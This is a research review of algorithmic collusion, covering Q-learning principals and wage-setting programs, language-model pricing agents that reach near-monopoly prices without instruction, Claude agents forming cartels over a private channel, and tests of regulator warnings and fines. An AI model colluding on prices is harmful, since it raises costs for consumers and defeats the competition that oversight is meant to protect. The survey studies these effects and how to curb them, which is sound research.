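*Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido, 2026) finds the same pattern in a theoretical model where two principals compete once to hire an agent. In equilibrium, both offers are equally attractive to the agent, and under mild conditions at least one principal would make no profit if the agent accepted its offer. The stronger principal only has to match the best offer its rival can make without losing money.

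One of Fu and Qi's findings on unequal principals does not follow from their model. They report that at γ = 0.5 the advantaged principal charges a rate above 0.5, because the agent works harder for it. But a lower cost raises effort by the same proportion at every rate, so the most profitable rate is still 0.5. Rounding in the agent's choice of effort might explain a small difference.

### A threat the learners did not use

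Evidence that the programs had learned to collude by threat would have to come from low values of γ, and most clearly from γ = 0, where each principal cares only about its own project. Qi does not calculate whether a threat could keep rates high in that case, but we can do so from the model's payoffs.

Suppose both principals charge 0.50 under a grim trigger, with 0.01 as the punishment rate. Each earns 0.0625 per period while the arrangement lasts. A principal that cuts to 0.49 earns 0.1250 once and about 0.0025 in every later period. The threat deters this cut if

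0.0625 ≥ (1 − δ) × 0.1250 + δ × 0.0025

which requires a discount factor δ of about 0.51 or more. Qi sets δ at 0.9. At that value, keeping the high rate is worth 0.625 in total and cutting it is worth only 0.147. The principals also have the one period of memory that a grim trigger needs.

High rates were therefore possible in theory, but the programs competed, unlike the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues. This counts against the idea that patient Q-learners with memory will learn to collude wherever collusion can be profitable. It also makes the paper's main claim of emergent collusion look weaker, since rates were highest where the principals had no conflict and lowest where collusion would have required a threat.

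The comparison with pricing is uneven, though, because the relative gain from undercutting is larger in Qi's model. In the logit market, the best price cut against a rival charging the monopoly price raises a seller's one-period profit by about a fifth, while undercutting in Qi's model doubles one-period profit. One period of punishment in Qi's model would cost the deviator only 0.054 after discounting, less than the 0.062 it gains, so the punishment has to last at least two periods to deter undercutting.

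The learning problem is also much larger. With 101 rates and one period of memory, each principal's table has just over a million entries, compared with 3,375 in the standard pricing experiment. Even with the slowest decline in exploration that Qi tests, random choices would reach each entry about 0.3 times on average, versus about twenty in Calvano and colleagues' main setting. Programs with so little experience could easily miss a profitable threat, so their failure to collude does not show that contracting programs would compete if they explored more.

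### Problems in the paper's own account

The printed algorithm for Qi's two principals casts doubt on this comparison because it lists the overlap, γ, as an input but never uses it. Each program updates its table only from its own profit, so the results would be the same at every level of overlap. Fu and Qi's printed algorithm does include the overlap, so Qi may have left it out of the printed steps.

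The update in Qi's printed algorithm also omits the discount factor and the next state, although the equations in the text include both. A program that followed the printed steps would maximize only its current profit, so the prospect of later punishment would not affect its choices. If the simulations worked this way, we would expect competition at γ = 0, and the stated δ of 0.9 had no effect.

The reported speed of learning is also hard to explain. In the one-principal experiment that varied memory, Qi reports that the programs settled after 250 to 310 iterations. The probability of a random choice declined as exp(−βt) with β = 5 × 10⁻⁶, so if an iteration is one period, a program would still choose at random 99.8 percent of the time after 310 iterations. With one period of memory, its table has 10,201 entries, and it could have updated at most 250 of them. With four periods of memory,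 the table has more than ten billion entries.

The reported profits raise the same doubt. They average about 1.081 or 1.082, including the returned investment. A principal that picked rates at random would earn 1.0825, and one that always chose the best rate would earn 1.125. If each "iteration" stood for many periods, the programs would have spent more time using what they had learned, and their average profit should be higher. The note to these results also leaves the number of simulations blank.

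The formula for the agent's profit in the two-principal model mistakenly includes a share of the investment that the principal has already taken back. If one project runs at a rate of 0.5 and an effort of 0.25, it brings in 1.25, but the formulas pay 1.125 to the principal and 0.625 to the agent, a total of 1.75. The error overstates the agent's earnings but does not change its choice of effort, because the extra payment does not depend on effort.

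### Do smarter principals cooperate?

Fu and Qi claimed in 2023 that more intelligent principals tend to cooperate, while less intelligent ones become short-sighted and compete. They equate intelligence with memory, but none of their experiments tests this claim. Every program has a single state, so it stores nothing about past rates, and it updates from current profit alone. The cooperative and competitive experiments differ in how much the principals' rewards overlap. Fu and Qi list remembering the opponent's previous choice as future work.

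Qi drops the claim from the 2024 abstract but still writes in the introduction that advanced memory helps the programs reach their results. The experiment that varies memory has only one principal, so there is no other principal to cooperate with. A proper test would hold γ at 0, vary the memory of two competing principals, and check whether rates rise and whether each principal punishes the other's rate cuts. Qi also writes in the abstract that the results hold with multiple principals and under uncertainty, but the experiments have at most two principals and no random outcomes.

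### Wages and other contracts

Few other experiments have rival learning programs set terms for workers. The closest is *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2023), in which two firms post tasks and wages for 104 workers, who differ in which firm's tasks they prefer. Each worker produces output worth 30. The competitive wage is 19.6, while firms that maximised their joint profit would pay 5.2. At either wage each firm hires 52 workers, and earns 541 under competition and 1,290 under full collusion. If both paid 5.2, one firm could raise its profit to 1,549 by paying 12.4 and attracting workers from the other.

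The firms use deep Q-networks, a neural-network form of Q-learning. Like Frick's pricing programs, these normally learn from random samples of stored experiences, which is called experience replay. Each sample here holds 32 experiences from a store of up to 100,000. Dawid and colleagues compared this method with a version that learned only from the latest experience, running each version 100 times for 500,000 periods. With replay, wages ended close to the competitive level in the vast majority of runs. Without it, wages ended well below that level in every run and very close to 5.2 in most.

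The researchers call the low wages collusion, but a second comparison suggests that threats were not necessary. On one type of platform, each firm could see the other's last wage. On the other, workers and firms agreed wages privately, so a firm could base its next wage only on its own last one and could not respond directly when its rival paid more. Standard theory predicts that collusion should be easier when firms can see each other's wages, yet without replay, wages were about as low on the private platform as on the open one.

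When workers' preferences were so strong that the firms no longer competed for the same people, the programs found the most profitable wage with or without replay. The low wages therefore seem to come from learning alongside a rival that is also learning. With four or five firms, wages without replay settled near the competitive level. This resembles Asker and colleagues' finding that learning mistakes in pricing become rarer as sellers are added.

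Dawid and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether an algorithm learns from a broad set of past observations. This method, called replay, kept wages near the competitive level when the researchers varied worker preferences, productivity and several learning settings. But a small store of experiences combined with infrequent network updates could lead to lower wages. Replay also doesn't guarantee competitive outcomes in other markets, since Frick's programs still ended above the competitive price on average.

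AI agents can also be the workers who bid for contracts. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025), language models bid for jobs on a simulated platform or skip a round to train. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, the models undercut one another, prices kept falling and the models trained less. They trained more when pay depended on the quality of the work than when it was a flat fee. The bidders here are the workers, so low prices benefit the clients, and the experiment gives no evidence on whether rival employers would hold pay down.

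Other work on learning contracts has no rival principals. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) trained a single principal to choose payments for an agent over a series of decisions, and found that it came close to the theoretical equilibrium. They then added a second agent but kept the single principal, which aimed to raise the agents' total welfare while paying them as little as possible.

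## Whether language models told only to seek profit reach high prices

Most of the programs described so far begin with almost no knowledge and improve by recording what each choice earned. An LLM pricing agent is instead a large language model that reads market history as text and chooses prices. Its developer has already trained it on a huge body of writing and then trained it to follow instructions. The model does not change while it sets prices, and each decision is a separate computation, so it can adapt only to what appears in its prompt, the text it receives each time. The prompt usually includes recent prices and profits, along with notes the model wrote in earlier periods.

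A pricing agent built on a language model could avoid the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. The main experiments with language models last 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if agents set prices once an hour.

### What "no prior knowledge" and "no instruction" can mean

A Q-learner has to learn that lower prices attract buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the main study of the question, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked newly started agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and all 40 answers were yes. "No prior knowledge" can therefore mean only that the model has no information about this particular market, such as its demand formula or its competitive price. The prompt does reveal the unit cost and a price above which nobody will buy, which the researchers set at 2.34 times the monopoly price. These two figures reveal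 less than the usual Q-learning menu of prices, which researchers build around the competitive and monopoly prices.

"No instruction to collude" is harder to define, because it describes only what the seller wrote, and the developer's training also shapes what the model does. In two of three trial runs, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue setting prices within the first six periods. In one refusal, it explained that its advice might take advantage of consumers. Asking the model about its intentions does not help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not, but models from the same family charged high prices in their experiments.

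The prompts also tell the agent to maximise profit "in the long run". This directs the agent to consider later periods, much as a high discount factor makes a Q-learner give weight to later profits, but it does not tell the agent to collude.

### One seller, then two

Fish and colleagues first tested five models as monopolists, because a model that cannot price well alone is a poor test of competition. Each model had three runs of 300 periods. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 reached the monopoly price, doing so within 100 periods in all three runs. In a separate test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could read its earlier notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them.

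They then put two GPT-4 agents in the standard logit market. In each period:

1. Each agent receives its goal, its cost and the price ceiling.
2. It reads up to 100 periods of history, showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit, and two files of plans and insights that it wrote in the previous period.
3. It writes down its reasoning, replaces the contents of both files and names a price.

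The agents cannot send each other messages, and the prompt does not mention that the competitor is a computer program.

The researchers compared two prompts that differ only in a few lines. Both make long-run profit the top priority and instruct the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1, here called the profit prompt, adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2, here called the undercutting prompt, allows risky or aggressive experiments and states that pricing below the competitor will typically sell more.

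Each prompt had 21 runs, and the results cover the last 50 periods. Prices were above the competitive level of 1.47 under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain Δ of about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and total profit was close to the monopoly level. Some of these agents charged more than the monopoly price, which reduces the sellers' joint profit.

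Agents given the profit prompt already knew that lower prices sell more, so the information in the undercutting prompt's hint about sales does not explain the difference, even though Asker and colleagues found that similar information lowered the prices Q-learners set. The wording must have changed how the agents used what they knew.

Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In a single auction, competition would push both bids up to the item's full value. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other included a reminder that higher bids win more often. Over 12 runs with each prompt, the average profit per bidder was 11.5 percent of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6 percent with the second. Two bidders who always bid zero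 would each earn an average of 50 percent, so even the agents given the first reminder fell well short of full collusion.

### Other models, same prompts

The price levels that the two prompts produce depend on the model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, at a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit corresponds to a Δ of only about 0.43. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would have a Δ of about 0.89, so prices must have differed widely, either between the two sellers or between runs. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but it was worse than GPT-4 at turning high prices into profit.

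Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model, again with 21 runs each. As with GPT-4, the profit prompt led to significantly higher prices and profits than the undercutting prompt. But only about three-quarters of the runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price, and one in twenty ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The wording of the prompt therefore affects prices in another developer's model too, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not replicate.

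### Testing the fear of a price war

A concern with avoiding price wars may be one reason for the difference. Fish and colleagues split the plans the agents wrote in the GPT-4 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By a measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one. About 60 percent of those 221 came from runs with the profit prompt, which produced slightly less than half of all the sentences.

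This correlation does not show that the sentences affected prices, since a model can write a reason that played no part in its decision. To test this, the researchers returned each of the 42 runs to an early point, between periods 2 and 13, erased the insights in one agent's notes and replaced its plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. They then compared the agent's next price with the one it had originally set.

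Across 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. The increase was 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt, as expected if the profit prompt already inclined agents to avoid price wars. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, so the erasure cannot explain both the rise and the fall.

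This is good evidence that price-war language raises prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap between final prices and the competitive level. Even under the undercutting prompt, the average final price was 0.22 above the competitive level, more than five times the average effect of the implanted warning. Repeated warnings might add up over many periods, but the test measures only the next price. The test also changes what one agent writes about retaliation without showing whether its rival would retaliate.

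Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation by estimating how each agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. A rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.010 in the next period under the profit prompt, but only 0.002 under the undercutting prompt. The responses faded gradually, and the researchers consider them consistent with rewards and punishments.

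However, these responses are too weak to deter a price cut. Under the profit prompt, the rival's responses over all later periods add up to about a fifth of the original cut. At the monopoly price, a small cut raises a seller's profit by as much as an equal cut by its rival would lower it. A seller that cut its price for one period would therefore later lose only about a fifth of what it gained. Larger cuts might provoke a stronger response than this average. But ordinary competition also makes sellers follow each other's prices. Near the competitive price, a seller that cared only about the current period would respond to a cut of 0.10 with a cut of about 0.04, four times the response under the profit prompt.

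In another test, of 12 runs, the researchers tried to make the agents less patient by altering the undercutting prompt to state that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before. This is little evidence on whether threats keep prices high, because the new prompt doesn't specify how much less later profit is worth, and in this market a long enough punishment can deter even fairly impatient sellers.

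### What the agent can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, varied the information in the prompts given to agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts told the agents to set prices independently and not to communicate with competitors. The researchers began with a close copy of the GPT-4 experiment, including the wording of the profit prompt, and then changed one or more features. They ran each version five times, and each agent made 300 decisions per run. They also searched the agents' notes for comments about the rival, such as how it might respond or how to avoid a price war.

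| Change to the original set-up | Average price | Notes that discuss the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 98% |
| Agent gives a probability for each of 21 prices | 1.94 | 96% |
| Rival's price hidden | 1.73 | 45% |
| Summary of results at each price instead of a period-by-period history | 1.71 | 82% |
| Summary, rival's price hidden, agent picks one of 21 prices | 1.63 | 6% |
| Summary, rival's price hidden, agent gives probabilities | 1.59 | 3% |

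In the unchanged set-up, the average price almost reached the monopoly level of 1.925, so this study confirms with a newer model that the original design produces high prices. But the result depends on that design. When an agent received only summaries, could not see the rival's price and chose a set of probabilities once every 50 periods, the average price fell to 1.53. Agents that saw only the last five periods in full still charged about the monopoly price, so the amount of history does not explain the drop.

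The contrast was sharper in a market with identical products. Each unit cost sellers 0.10, buyers would pay up to 0.36, and competition would bring the price to between 0.10 and 0.126. Agents that saw the full history and chose a price every period charged an average of 0.322 over five runs, leaving buyers with 15 percent of the available surplus. Agents that saw summaries but not the rival's price, and chose probabilities every 25 or 50 periods, charged an average of 0.113 over ten runs of 2,000 periods each, leaving buyers with 95 percent of the surplus.

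The agents that updated every 50 periods had the profit prompt, while those that updated every 25 periods had a neutral one. The instruction that led GPT-4 to near-monopoly profits therefore did not keep prices high when the agents had less information about their rival. Fish and colleagues showed that wording affects prices when agents have the same information. Bichler and colleagues' finding that information also affects prices, with much the same wording, is compatible with that. The two findings do conflict over what a regulator should inspect, because the same prompt can come with competitive prices in one system and near-monopoly prices in another.

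Bichler and colleagues also tried larger markets and a second model, but ran each setup only once. With three agents that saw the full history, the lowest price in the identical-product market averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods. With four, every agent charged the maximum of 0.36 from period 74 onwards. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra alternately raised and undercut a high price, and the market price averaged about 0.29. These runs show that high prices are possible with more sellers or another model, but not how common they are.

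### Punishment, textbook knowledge or caution

An agent might keep its price high because it has learned during the run that its rival punishes price cuts. If so, hiding the rival's price should weaken the threat and lower prices. When Bichler and colleagues hid it, prices did fall, but only to 1.73, which is still more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This test is weaker than removing a Q-learner's memory, because an agent can partly infer a rival's price cut from its own lost sales.

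One of the single runs is more direct evidence against punishment. Two Gemini agents with different kinds of output and history sold identical products, and each could see the other's price. In each of the last 100 periods, one agent charged the maximum price of 0.36. The other undercut it by one step in about a third of those periods, took the whole market each time and earned 66 percent of the profit. The first agent never punished the undercutting by lowering its own price.

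A second possibility is that the model recalls from its training text that price wars hurt everyone. This would explain how agents can mention price wars without having been through one, and why a single sentence can raise prices as early as the second period. But recalled knowledge is not enough by itself, because Gemini had the same training whether it saw full histories or summaries. It may need to see a rival before it applies what it recalls. Fish and colleagues leave open what in the training causes the behaviour, since researchers cannot yet reliably trace a model's output to particular documents. They suggest that models might learn collusive pricing from published research and court cases about it.

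The profit prompt could also make agents cautious, because it includes an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and trying a low price may reduce profit for a while. An agent that starts with a high price may then never find out how much it would earn by cutting it. Prices above the monopoly level fit this explanation better than skilful collusion, because skilful colluders would lower them. So does the lack of experimentation in the unchanged Gemini set-up, where agents repeated their previous price in 92 percent of their last 50 decisions. At prices that high, each agent could have raised its profit for that period by a fifth or more by undercutting. But caution cannot explain all the results, since GPT-4 also priced high when its prompt included encouragement to experiment aggressively, and agents with the profit prompt competed when they had less information.

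The agents' notes do not settle whether concern about the rival's response is the main cause of high prices. Replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices about as much as hiding the rival's price. But agents given summaries still discussed the rival in 82 percent of their notes, compared with 45 percent when the rival's price was hidden. If that concern were the main cause, prices should have fallen much less with summaries.

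The idea that the agents recalled advice about price wars, and that a cautious prompt and detailed information about the rival reinforced it, fits these results better than the idea that they learned a threat during the run. The missing experiment is the test Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learners, in which researchers force one agent to cut its price. It would be easy to run because researchers can restart a language-model market from any period. If the rival's response made the cut unprofitable, that would support the explanation that agents keep prices high to avoid punishment. If the cut was profitable and the agent then kept its price low, caution had probably stopped it from trying a cut on its own. Describing the same payoffs without words such as "price" and "competitor" would help test the role of textbook knowledge, since the agent would have less reason to recall advice about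 price wars.

### Agents that can exchange messages

Some experiments let the agents talk to each other. These test whether language models will make an explicit agreement, which is a separate question from whether high prices arise without communication.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight Claude agents with the same wholesale cost set prices in a market, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The same concern appeared in GPT-4's private notes, but the Claude agent could propose a cartel to its rivals.

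When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. This version is closer to the experiments with two silent sellers, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers of identical products would also match each other under full competition, at a price near cost, and Anthropic does not say in its account how high the matched prices were.

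A LessWrong post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes a simulated market in which agents were told to maximise cumulative profit and had an optional chat channel. Without being told to collude, models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set price floors. Under a law that targets communication between firms, such messages would be much easier to act on than matching high prices that two agents reached silently.

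## Whether language-model collusion survives differences between sellers

Most experiments with language-model agents that don't communicate with each other give every seller the same model, prompt and information. Real competitors may buy their software from different suppliers and give it different goals. If an agent keeps its price high because it predicts that its rival will do the same, a rival that works differently might disrupt the collusion.

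Two studies test whether language-model collusion survives differences between sellers, and they seem to disagree. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several kinds of difference between two sellers lowered prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from four companies and found no general tendency for mixing to lower profits. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare their mixed markets with different baselines.

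### Why one impatient seller can spoil a high price

Keppo and colleagues start with a simple model in which two sellers can each charge only a high price or the competitive price, and both follow a grim trigger. A seller that cuts its price gains G in that period. If its rival notices, the seller then loses L in every later period, compared with what it would have earned at the high price. With ρ as the probability that the rival notices, the seller keeps its price high only if its discount factor satisfies

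δ ≥ G / (G + ρL)

Both sellers have to meet this condition. In the two-price logit market from earlier, G is 0.0304 and L is 0.1146, so a seller whose rival notices every cut needs a δ of at least 0.21 to keep its price high. An impatient seller gains as much from a cut as a patient one, but gives less weight to the later losses. At δ = 0.95, losing 0.1146 in every later period counts as a loss of 2.18 today. At δ = 0.1 it counts as only 0.013, less than the gain of 0.0304, so the seller cuts. A patient seller that expects this has no reason to keep its own price high.

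Poor information lowers ρ, the probability that a seller notices its rival's price cut. If the rival notices only one cut in ten, the required δ rises to 0.73. The model therefore predicts that the well-informed seller will be the one to cheat, because its poorly informed rival is unlikely to notice.

### Two sellers that differ in one respect

To test these predictions, Keppo and colleagues put pairs of agents in the standard logit market, using an openly available DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They set each agent's patience by writing a discount factor into its prompt, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one. They ran each pairing 10 times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping a run early if the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row.

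| Pair of sellers | Price | Above the competitive price | Average periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Larger and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | Never settled |
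| Language model and Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never settled |

The pair with unequal patience ended at a price almost exactly halfway between those of the patient pair and the impatient pair. Replacing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered the price, but the mismatch itself did not lower it further.

The remaining 10 percent may not need a threat either. In the run Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. If a seller in this market knows that its rival will always choose the most profitable reply for the current period, it does best to charge about 1.64. The patient agent may have arrived at its price just by anticipating such replies, as the slow seller does in Brown and MacKay's model.

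The result for unequal information fits the theory better. The agent that could not see its rival's prices settled on 1.60 and did not follow when its rival tried to move up to 1.65. The informed agent then dropped the attempt and settled just below its rival, at 1.55. But the experiment did not include a pair in which neither agent could see its rival's prices, so it cannot show whether the result comes from the difference between the agents or from one agent having less information. Prices also fell when Bichler and colleagues hid rivals' prices from both sellers.

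Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with one of 14 billion parameters hardly changed the price, although the two took more than twice as long to settle. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that the smaller one learned to follow. In the run they examine, however, the larger model ended up undercutting the smaller one, charging 1.75 against 1.80. At those prices the larger model earns about 15 percent more.

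### A language model against a trained Q-learner

Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learners against each other until their rules stopped changing, and then matched them with language models. The Q-learner kept its rule fixed in 10 runs and continued learning in another 10. None of the 20 runs settled within 1,000 periods. In one run, the language model tried to hold its price at 1.59, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the language model lowered its price to 1.51. The researchers conclude that the Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation.

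The failure to settle is clear, but the table's prices exaggerate how competitive these markets were. For runs that never settled, Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two prices in the final period, whereas the other rows give averages.

The cause is also uncertain. Collusion between Q-learners breaks down when they face another Q-learner they haven't met before, so the partner's unfamiliarity, rather than its different software, may explain the result here. The Q-learners may also have been poorly trained. The paper gives β = 0.004 for the decline in exploration, a thousand times the value that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. At that rate, each program makes only about 250 random choices in training.

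A language model can reach high prices with a very different program if that program responds in a simple way. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a period without sales. The products were identical, so equal prices split the market and counted as a sale for both. From period 3 the language model matched the rule's price exactly, and both prices climbed to the maximum by period 21.

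Language models can also profit from other learners by competing. In another set-up, Bichler and colleagues' language-model agents used summaries of their own results to choose a probability for each price every 25 periods. Over 2,000 periods against each of four standard learning algorithms, they earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting with high prices.

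### Models from four companies

Lee used the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each company's settings allow. Four sellers competed in the logit market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. All received the same short instruction to maximise long-run profit. They saw the last 20 periods and could keep brief notes, but could not communicate with each other.

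Of the eleven markets, four had a single model, six had two sellers from each of two models, and one had all four models. Each market had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table covers the last 50 periods of each run, and a run counts as settled if prices moved in no more than five of them.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain Δ | Average Δ of the matching one-model markets | Settled runs out of 20 |
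|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
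| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Even when all sellers used the same model, the outcome depended heavily on which model it was. In 14 of the 20 GPT-only runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left the market, so GPT's negative Δ does not mean that it competed.

Δ averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the one-model markets, a difference that is not statistically significant. Adding Gemini tended to raise profits above the average of the matching one-model markets, while mixing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT tended to lower them. The largest fall came when all four models sold in the same market, and half of those runs ended near the competitive outcome. None of these individual effects is significant on Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, so the overall pattern is more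 reliable than the estimate for any one combination.

### Who sets the price and who profits

In Lee's experiment, Gemini leads by starting highest, at 3.00 in every run, and by no longer cutting its price while it is still high. No model leads by raising a low price. Claude always opens at 2.50, DeepSeek at 2.74 on average and GPT at 1.87. Prices fall quickly during the first 30 periods, and then Gemini and Claude barely change theirs.

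Sellers that price slightly lower gain most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek's sellers a Δ of 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four competed, but the figures for that market put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

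Early in the runs, Gemini often responded to undercuts by cutting its own price. After period 30, it cut in the next period after only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude after 18 percent. Retaliation this infrequent is a weak deterrent at best, and sellers had much to gain from undercutting. A seller that drops to 1.50 while its three rivals charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

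Four of the Gemini-only runs are even harder to explain by fear of punishment. All four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned about 0.034. A seller that cut to 2.00 would have earned about 0.487, fourteen times as much. Even if the others had matched the cut immediately, each would have earned 0.20. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they were failing to try prices that would have made all of them better off.

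Bichler and colleagues found a similar division of profit between agents that ran on the same model but received different information. One agent saw the full price history and repeatedly returned to a high price. The other saw only summaries of its own results, followed at a lower price, and took 71 percent of the profit in the last 100 periods. The market price averaged about 0.26, where cost was 0.10 and the maximum was 0.36. With three sellers and a mixture of set-ups, prices fell to about the competitive level. These results, too, came from single runs.

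### Why the two studies differ

Keppo and colleagues compare most of their mixed pairs with a pair of patient, well-informed agents, the pair most likely to collude. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the one-model markets. By Lee's standard, unequal patience had almost no effect in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, because the mixed pair's 10 percent premium is close to the two matched pairs' average of 11 percent.

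The choice of measure matters even more in Keppo and colleagues' check with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Over five runs of each pairing, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the two-seller monopoly price of 1.93. Unequal patience lowered the average to 2.00 and unequal information lowered it to 2.09, both closer to the price a cartel would choose. If both sellers charged these averages, the profit gain Δ would rise from 0.14 for the patient pair to 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal information. Keppo and colleagues, however, read the lower prices as further evidence that differences weaken collusion.

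The studies also differ in that Keppo and colleagues change an agent's goal, information or type of algorithm, while Lee changes the company that made the model. Keppo and colleagues came closest to Lee's comparison when they paired a larger model with a smaller one, and prices stayed high.

In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices moved closer to the competitive level as identical patient sellers were added, but they were still 46 percent above it with three sellers, 23 percent with four and 15 percent with five. The study reports that adding sellers eventually broke up collusion, with premiums of 36, 11 and 3 percent. Those premiums are too low because the study measures all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, instead of the correct benchmarks of 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31. The five sellers' prices never settled, but even the lowest in the final period was well above the competitive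 level.

### Trying to bring prices down

In one experiment, Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how. With this instruction, two patient agents priced at 1.04, barely above cost, instead of 2.31. Since the agents could lower their prices when told to, it is unlikely that the high prices came only from not understanding that they could charge less. Few firms would choose such an instruction voluntarily, because at 1.04 each agent earns about a tenth of the competitive profit.

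Garra tried a milder warning that a regulator was watching the market and might penalise sustained high prices. With the profit prompt and two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58. Six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price, compared with all seven without the warning.

Garra then removed the warning and instead deducted a penalty from the profits that the agents saw, using a formula hidden from them. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. If both sellers kept charging the monopoly price, each would earn about 0.174 per period after the penalty, less than the 0.223 it would earn by competing. The average price fell to 1.51, and three of seven runs ended above the competitive level. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they had guessed a regulator was involved. They were responding to low profits at high prices,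 which suggests that they do not simply follow textbook advice about price wars regardless of what they earn.

In another version, Garra added a third seller that picked random prices between 1.43 and 1.52. The language models lowered their prices to 1.33, below the competitive price of 1.39 against such a rival. The third seller could not be persuaded or punished, but it also took customers, so it is unclear from this test which of these lowered the models' prices.

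*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with enforced penalties in a market where two firms choose quantities of two products. Each firm can make one product more cheaply. Collusion here means dividing the market by product, with each firm specialising in one. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), relative to how far the firms would specialise under competition. They used three models, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

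| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44% |
| Monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 6% |

The ban explicitly covered market division but made little difference. GPT-5 mini's average score rose under it, from 2.93 to 3.60. The same model cut its prices almost to cost when Keppo and colleagues told it not to collude, so the effect of an instruction depends on its wording or the task as well as on the model.

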